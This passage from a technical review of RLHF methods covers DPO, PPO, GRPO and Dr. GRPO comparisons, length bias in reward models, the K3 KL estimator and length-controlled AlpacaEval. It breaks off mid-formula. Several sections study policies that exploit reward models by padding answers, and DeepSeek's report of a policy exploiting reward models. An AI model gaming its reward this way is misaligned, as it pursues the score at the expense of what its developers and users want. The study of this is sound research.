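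The two groups also used different settings for DPO. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the Allen Institute group tried several values of each and preferred a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The groups also seem to disagree about batch size. When the Allen Institute group generated 512 answers at a time, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell by 0.6. They still updated the policy on 64 answers at a time, so the later updates used answers from an outdated policy. Xu and colleagues had increased both the number of answers generated at a time and the number used in each update.

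The studies most consistently support training on the policy's own recent answers. It remains unclear whether PPO improves on REINFORCE, because only the Cohere group ran both, and its PPO was weak.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Meta, tested the point about recent answers more directly. Using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the researchers kept DPO's loss and changed only how often the model that wrote the training answers received the latest weights.

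| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Win rate on general requests, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Lanchantin and colleagues, who did not run PPO, found that fresh answers made much more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In mathematics, updating the generating model's weights only every 100 steps worked just as well, at 58.9%. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' results for iterative DPO on safety, but not with their results in programming, where it failed.

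*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a public preference dataset, describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO. The team chose RLOO because an earlier comparison with similar data and reward models had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO. Training with their best reward model raised the model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. This shows that RLOO works at this size, but the team did not train a PPO model for comparison.

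Other studies compare DPO with its variants and mostly find small differences. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025), DPO and two variants performed similarly at their best settings but diverged at other settings, so a new method can easily look good when compared with a poorly tuned competitor.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 19 variants on school mathematics with the same code and five random seeds each. None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. One variant, SimPO, was clearly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% of answers correct against 49.1%, but was ahead at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9%. Part of that reversal came from differences in how well the models followed the required answer format. Li's results include no PPO run either, but they show that rankings from a single model size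 may not hold at other sizes. That caution applies to all three dialogue results from 2024, and to Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), who compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at one size in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*.

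## A study of how much of RLHF's gain is response length

Researchers compare RLHF methods mainly by win rate, and a model can sometimes win more comparisons just by writing longer answers. In its post on its 2020 summarization paper, OpenAI wrote that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models converged on the longest length allowed.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would prefer each model's summaries at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. Its inputs were the models that had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, which amounts to

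$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i - a_j + c\,\log\frac{\text{len}_i}{\text{len}_j}$$

Here p is the chance that a labeler prefers model i's summary to model j's, each a measures how good a model's summaries are apart from their length, and c measures how much length counts. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero. This calculation lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate from about 70% to the 65% mentioned earlier. In log odds that is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the policy's advantage.

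Length could make little difference in this task. To limit its effect, OpenAI had kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. OpenAI asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while other labelers preferred it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix table gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were about equal, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for the labelers.

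The paper's agreement-rate tables show the same tendency. Given two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. In one comparison, a larger reward model was more biased than a smaller one. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice 84.6% of the time, while the larger model did so 58.4% of the time.

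### Three datasets and a 7-billion-parameter model

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's improvement comes from length on tasks that leave more room for long answers. The group, from the University of Texas at Austin, Princeton and the software company Salesforce, published the final version in 2024. Earlier researchers had noticed that RLHF made answers longer but, according to the group, had largely dismissed this as an artifact of PPO.

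The experiments used LLaMA-7B and Hugging Face's training library. To save memory, the group trained low-rank adapters, which add a small number of new weights and leave the model's original weights unchanged. Each PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs. The preferences in all three datasets favor helpfulness but come from different sources.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Open-ended questions | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Conversations from Anthropic's dataset |
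| Source of the preferences | People's choices | Upvotes | A model told to write a good and a bad answer |
| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average answer before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |

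On WebGPT, a dataset OpenAI released in 2021, the reward model was only six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. PPO then more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. On Stack, answers averaged 257 tokens against a limit of 256 (the count presumably includes one extra token), so practically every answer ran on until the program cut it off.

Some of the paper's sample outputs read like padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer had seven sentences, which covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But another sample improved. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the SFT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups", while the PPO policy chose iron nails and aluminum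 nails and explained at length why the other options were wrong.

### Measuring the gain at equal length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the group sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward of the SFT and PPO answers within each bucket. It then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The group called this average non-length reward gain and used it to estimate how much PPO raises the reward without changing the length.

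Here is an example with invented numbers and only two buckets:

| Length | SFT answers | Their average reward | PPO answers | Their average reward | Gain within the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 tokens | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 181–200 tokens | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.9 | |

PPO raised the average reward by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. But within each length bucket, its answers scored only 0.1 higher than SFT answers. The gain not due to length is therefore 0.1, or 14% of the total, and the remaining 86% arose because PPO moved most of its answers into the longer bucket.

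These were the results for the real models:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Longer answers accounted for almost all of the improvement in reward on WebGPT and about half of it on Stack. The share may have been smaller on Stack because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit. Singhal and colleagues also suspected that qualities other than length matter more for technical questions.

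The 2.0% is less reliable than it looks. On WebGPT and Stack, few SFT answers were as long as the PPO answers, and a length bucket with answers from only one model allows no comparison. The group therefore added runs with three times the usual KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The average rewards elsewhere in the paper imply somewhat different overall gains, of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, so all these shares are approximate. Still, length accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD under either penalty.

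The measure also counts the reward for useful additions, such as a correct fact, as a length effect, because they move the answer to a longer bucket. The results therefore show that the policy earned its reward mainly by writing more, but they leave open whether the additional text was good.

### A reward for length alone

The group's best-known experiment removed the reward model entirely. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer:

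$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns the maximum reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. This reward depends only on the answer's length, although the usual KL penalty still applied.

For comparison, the group sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. It measured quality with AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators that were built on OpenAI's models and compared answers to 500 test prompts. The table gives win rates against the SFT model and average lengths in tokens.

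| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the differences between the top two rows are too small to distinguish from chance.

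The simplest explanation, that the judges just rewarded length, does not fit the results on WebGPT and RLCD. The longest of eight SFT answers was about 20 tokens longer there than the length-only policy's answers, but it did 8 and 12 points worse, respectively, and did not significantly beat ordinary SFT answers. On WebGPT, the ordinary PPO policy wrote almost twice as much as the length-only policy but had about the same win rate. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that AlpacaFarm might be biased toward long answers, and relied more on other measures for this reason.

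Training for length must therefore have changed something besides the length. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so a policy trained to write more may learn to add description instead, which avoids a large penalty. The results on RLCD fit this explanation. Without the penalty, answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell by 13 points. Removing the penalty made little difference on the other two datasets.

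A more complicated bias could also produce this pattern. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, found that human and GPT annotators both tended to prefer the longer of two answers when the difference in length was moderate, but that people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was large. Neither tendency was strong. Judges like these might reward an increase from 59 tokens to 98 but not an increase to 163. The comparison with the longest of eight answers is also imperfect, because the longest answer may be the one that rambles most.

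Two policies can also have equal win rates over the SFT model and still differ in quality. Singhal and colleagues compared the length-only policy directly with ordinary PPO in the first version of the paper, from October 2023. The length-only policy won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and RLCD, which is close to a tie, but only 43% on Stack. The learned reward model was therefore clearly better on Stack, where the bucket analysis had also found the largest gain apart from length.

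### Changing PPO to keep answers short

The group next looked for the part of the process that makes answers grow. It tried four changes to PPO:

- It raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.
- It rescaled each reward using a moving average of the mean and standard deviation, a step that the Fudan group had also tested.
- It replaced very long answers in each batch with other answers from the same batch, so that the policy never learned from them.
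- It added a length term to the reward.

The reward with the length term is

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards and N is about the SFT model's average length. With N at 100, an answer of 150 tokens loses half a standard deviation and an answer of 50 tokens gains half.

The next table gives win rates against ordinary PPO, so 50% is a tie. A dash means that training failed to raise the reward.

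| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% (100 tokens) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Higher KL coefficient | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Long answers left out | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 44% (72) |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate. The reward model's average score fell from 0.25 to −0.05, so the longer answers had scored higher without being noticeably better to the judges. Rescaling may work partly as a stronger KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by it.

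Elsewhere the changes helped less. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model, and tripling the KL coefficient did not shorten answers on RLCD. In the bucket analysis, the policy gained less total reward after each change, but length accounted for about the same share of the gain. When the group penalized length on WebGPT and Stack, the reward stopped rising, which suggests that PPO had trouble finding other ways to increase it.

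Two tests in the appendix provide better evidence that PPO is not the cause. The group trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the preferred answer. It gave somewhat lower scores to longer answers (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO training against it did not lengthen the policy's answers. PPO therefore does not lengthen answers under every reward.

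The effect also occurs without PPO. The group trained models on the helpfulness datasets with DPO, which learns from the same preference pairs, and the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### How reward models come to favor length

To measure the bias, the group sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward. For the standard reward models, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. These correlations are strong given that the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs.

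The group tried three ways of changing the training data. Balancing removes pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. Random pairing adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, ranks above a good answer to a different prompt, which trains the reward model to reward relevance. Truncation keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had the lowest confidence, roughly half of the data.

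| Accuracy and correlation with length | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack. The WebGPT reward model then predicted people's preferences hardly better than chance, while the Stack model kept some accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed after balancing, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the only cause.

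Stack also provides the clearest case of RLHF improving answers without lengthening them. The policy trained against the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Judges that simply preferred longer answers would have favored ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO was a weak opponent here because most of its answers were cut off at the length limit, but that can't be the whole explanation. The policy trained against the random-pairing reward model averaged 256 tokens and also ran into the limit, yet it beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time.

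On the other two datasets, the modified reward models did not lead to better answers than ordinary PPO. The closest results were 49% for random pairing on WebGPT, with answers of 139 tokens instead of 230, and 50% for truncation on RLCD.

To find out how the bias develops, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the difference over the second through fifth passes. The average was close to zero for most pairs, so the reward models had learned almost nothing from them.

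The exceptions were closely related to length. The preferred answer was nearly always the longer one where the average was large and positive, and usually the shorter one where it was large and negative. In the negative cases, the reward model had confidently chosen the longer answer. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where the policy had also improved least apart from length. The group concluded that reward models fail to learn from most comparisons and depend too much on a small number of easy ones, in which the longer answer wins.

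The evidence that reward models rely on length is strong, but the explanation that easy pairs are the main cause is less secure. If it were right, removing those pairs by truncation should have greatly weakened the correlation. It did on Stack, where the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but on WebGPT it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. The group also tried the reverse, removing the uncertain pairs in the middle and training on the rest, and found the same pattern.

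A more general explanation is that preference pairs don't record why one answer was preferred. Longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model that rewards length and one that rewards useful content can rank most pairs the same way. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a known limit of preference data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Separating length from content requires pairs in which only one of them changes. Kim, Oh and Lee construct such pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* to train reward models that distinguish content from verbosity.

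### What was new in the study

OpenAI had already reported that RLHF made summaries longer, that labelers preferred longer ones, that its reward model exaggerated this preference, and that length explained part of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 paper for the increase in length. They added the length-only reward, systematic tests of each stage, and evidence that the problem comes from the reward model and its data.

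Their percentages are much higher than OpenAI's but do not contradict them. OpenAI estimated the share of *human preference* that length explained, while Singhal and colleagues estimated the share of the *reward model's score* that it explained. A policy can gain nearly all its extra reward from length while people like its answers for other reasons. The 2023 experiments used no human judges, and the group did not calculate win rates at equal length, which Huang and colleagues later did for summaries.

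The tasks and reward models differed as well. An answer of 100 tokens can double in length, but OpenAI's summaries had to stay under 48 tokens. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers about 70% of the time on its supervised model's summaries, 13 points more than always choosing the longer one. On WebGPT, the lead was only six points. But length still explained most of the policy's gain with the RLCD reward model, even though that model beat the same rule by 17 points.

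In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues warned that the findings might not apply to larger, closed models or to companies with better preference data. They checked part of this by training reward models on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These reward models were only slightly more accurate, and Singhal and colleagues did not train policies against them.

### Length bias in newer reward models

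By 2026 the bias had reversed in some reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

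The oldest of the five reward models, from 2023, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This supports the view that the bias comes largely from the data, although the older and newer models also differ in design.

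Outside mathematics, it is not obvious how an unbiased reward model should treat length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target.

Policies still learn to write longer answers when the reward allows it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and a reward model doubled the average length of its answers on a test of difficult user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the reward also took length into account, the model's score on the test rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers grew by only seven tokens. Most of that improvement evidently did not depend on longer answers.

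## The length term in DeepSeek's GRPO

Answers can also grow longer without a reward model that favors length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems with rewards from programs that check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training while its answers grew steadily longer. DeepSeek took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. In March 2025, researchers in Singapore argued that part of the growth in length could come from a division in the training formula.

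### The GRPO objective

The formula belongs to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to PPO. Like RLOO, it needs no value model. The policy writes a group of G answers to each question, and GRPO maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

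Here L_i is the number of tokens in answer i, and r_i is the answer's reward. C is PPO's clipped term for one token, calculated with the advantage A_i, and D is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token.

Subtracting the group's average reward works much like RLOO's baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group's rewards on the same scale. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by L_i averages over an answer's tokens, which gives every answer the same total weight whatever its length.

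In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics, PPO with λ at 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ at 1 nearly matched it. The Cohere group had also found that a λ of 1 worked best.

DeepSeek has used GRPO with several kinds of reward. In 2024 it used a learned reward model for mathematics. For R1-Zero it used only programs that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. For R1, the version meant for general use, it added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training with them led the policy to exploit them. The helpfulness comparisons came from another DeepSeek model, not from people, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths to limit length bias.

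### Why long wrong answers cost less

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that because of the division by length, training discourages each token of a wrong answer less strongly when the answer is longer. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one.

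Without the division, every token would have a weight of −1, as in REINFORCE.

The effect is reversed for right answers. With an advantage of +1, each token of the short answer gets +0.01 and each token of the long one gets +0.001, so the formula favors short answers. The overall effect on length depends on how many answers are right.

DeepSeek published the length term in 2024 but had not discussed this consequence. The revised R1 report gives a version of the objective that omits the term and treats each answer as a single action, so readers cannot tell whether DeepSeek divided by length when it trained R1-Zero.

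Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in the code of five open-source PPO programs. It does not appear in PPO's objective as they write it, although DeepSeek's 2024 paper includes it there too. They suspected that the practice came from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of equal length and dividing by that length is harmless. Singhal and colleagues had used one of the five, Hugging Face's library, but answers in their experiments did not grow longer when the reward model favored short ones.

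### Questions with nearly uniform rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question, so here are two groups of that size:

| | 8 of 16 right | 1 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Right answer's advantage before dividing | +0.50 | +0.94 |
| Right answer's advantage after dividing | +1.00 | +3.87 |
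| Wrong answer's advantage before dividing | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Wrong answer's advantage after dividing | −1.00 | −0.26 |

The division doubles the advantages for the first question and quadruples them for the second. A question with 15 right answers out of 16 gets the same boost as the second. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. OpenAI's 2019 code also divided advantages by a standard deviation, but it calculated one for the whole minibatch, which leaves the relative weights of the questions unchanged.

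Leaving the division out is better for maximizing average reward, but keeping it might make sense for someone who cares most about rarely solved questions, because it gives those questions extra weight.

### The corrected version

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The code still divides the sum over tokens, but by a constant such as the maximum answer length. The advantage is now the reward minus the group's average, which differs from RLOO's advantage only by a constant factor. The corrected algorithm is therefore close to the one the Cohere group had recommended a year earlier, with PPO's clipping added.

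The researchers compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. A correct final answer earned 1 and anything else 0, and there was no KL penalty. Under both formulas, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about the same, but GRPO had lengthened wrong answers in particular, and the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter ones. The researchers saw a similar difference in total length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

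This is good evidence that the formula affects length, because the two runs differed only in the formula. The correction saved tokens but did not make the model more accurate, so the result supports a narrower claim than the name "done right" suggests.

The group's best-known result came from training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100s. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems. The group did not train a model with GRPO using the same recipe, so the score does not show that the new formula helped.

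Liu and colleagues themselves gave a reason for caution about such gains. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4% after training. But the untrained model scored 38.2% when given the bare question, without the chat format used in training. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore reflected ability that the model already had but that the chat format had obscured.

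### Self-reflection in the base model

DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often while reconsidering its work. Liu and colleagues tested whether such behavior was new by giving 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and corrected itself. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

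The group counted a passage as self-reflection only if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "double-check", and GPT-4o-mini also judged it to be self-reflection. The list leaves out "wait", the word DeepSeek had tracked, because it produced too many false matches. The counts therefore show that self-reflection existed before reinforcement learning, but they do not test the sudden change DeepSeek described. R1-Zero's responses did contain self-reflection more often than its base model's.

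Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each question that had prompted some self-reflection. For nearly half of these questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. They acknowledge that this result doesn't show whether reflection helped the model find good solutions during training.

### How much the term matters

The length term is unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's growth. By Liu and colleagues' own measurements, the average right answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the term favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. The pressure to lengthen wrong answers could have lengthened right ones somewhat too, because the policy can't reliably predict which answers will be right. But a reward for correctness also encourages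 longer reasoning, which lets a model check its work and try other approaches. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

Longer answers are not always better, however. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) reports that on hard problems, a model trained with GRPO was right in 83% of the shortest quarter of its answers, which averaged about 12,700 tokens, and in 60% of the longest quarter, which averaged about 23,800. The hardest of these problems may have led to the longest answers, so length itself need not have caused the errors.

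A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had identified the same term four days before Liu and colleagues. In *DAPO* (2025), they argued that it penalizes long gibberish too little and weakens what the policy learns from good long answers. Their solution divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, every token then has a weight of 1/1,100 before its advantage is applied. The change raised their model's AIME score from 41% to 42%, the smallest of five improvements that together raised it from 30% to 50%. They valued it mainly for steadier training and healthier growth in answer length.

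Later experiments disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer wrong answers than right ones, as Liu and colleagues would predict. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that DAPO's version consistently produced longer answers than GRPO, without higher accuracy in the cases tested. The two results are compatible if the balance of right and wrong answers differed, because removing the term also removes the pressure to keep right answers short. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers usually balance each other in an update. The bias matters more in GSPO, a later variant that clips whole answers instead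 of tokens.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta and several universities. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, compared GRPO's averaging with two alternatives, and found that DAPO's averaging reached the highest final accuracy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. They concluded that such choices mostly change how fast a model improves and have little effect on its final performance. Their runs could not show runaway length, though, because the program cut off overlong reasoning and made the model answer.

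At a much smaller scale, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% for two Dr. GRPO runs of a 1-billion-parameter model and 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gap between the methods is no larger than the difference between the two random seeds. Together, these studies support Dr. GRPO more for saving tokens than for improving accuracy. The practical guide *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends it for runs in which answers get longer without becoming more accurate.

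### The KL estimate

Critics have also found a fault in how GRPO applies the KL penalty. OpenAI had subtracted the penalty from the reward. DeepSeek put it directly into the objective, using an estimate known as K3:

$$D = u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}$$

DeepSeek called this estimate unbiased. Its value is unbiased, because its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence. But training uses the gradient, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both show that K3's gradient is biased. It weights the change in a token's log probability by u − 1 instead of the correct log u.

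| Reference model's probability | Policy's probability | Weight from K3 | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | +99 | +4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.99 | −4.6 |

When the policy samples a token that it has made very unlikely, K3 raises the token's probability about 21 times too strongly. When the policy overuses a token that the reference model would rarely write, K3 lowers the token's probability at about a fifth of the proper strength. The weak correction is more worrying for RLHF because the penalty exists to prevent such drift. OpenAI's older method gives the correct gradient.

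Where the penalty is applied may also affect length. DeepSeek noted that in PPO the penalties on all the tokens add up, so a long answer can lose more reward, which may hold length down. GRPO averages the penalties over the answer, which removes this effect.

For problems with checkable answers, many groups avoid the issue by dropping the penalty, as Liu et al., Khatri et al. and the DAPO team did. They saw less need to keep the model close to its starting point because there was no learned reward model for it to exploit.

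### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek corrected the estimate in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The ratio has a nonzero gradient even when it equals 1, which supplies the missing part and brings the weight to log u. DeepSeek wrote that the old estimate could produce noisy updates and unstable training, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better.

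The same report calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, but it keeps the division by each answer's length. DeepSeek controls length through the reward, with an explicit penalty in reasoning and agent tasks. For V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version, it reduced that penalty to allow longer reasoning, and the model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

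According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still trains its specialist models with GRPO, but it has stopped using reward models that output a single score learned from human comparisons. For tasks without checkable answers, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria. V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained each with a different length penalty.

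## What corrections for length achieved

DeepSeek builds its length penalties into the reward. Other researchers have corrected for length in the judges that compare finished models, where such corrections first became widely used.

### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that Stanford researchers developed alongside AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 Turbo answers every instruction, then acts as the judge and compares its own answer with that of the model under test. The resulting win rate is easy to inflate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates with those for the ordinary prompt:

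| | Concise: plain | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: plain | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: plain | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The corrected figures come from a logistic regression on the judge's choices:

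$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

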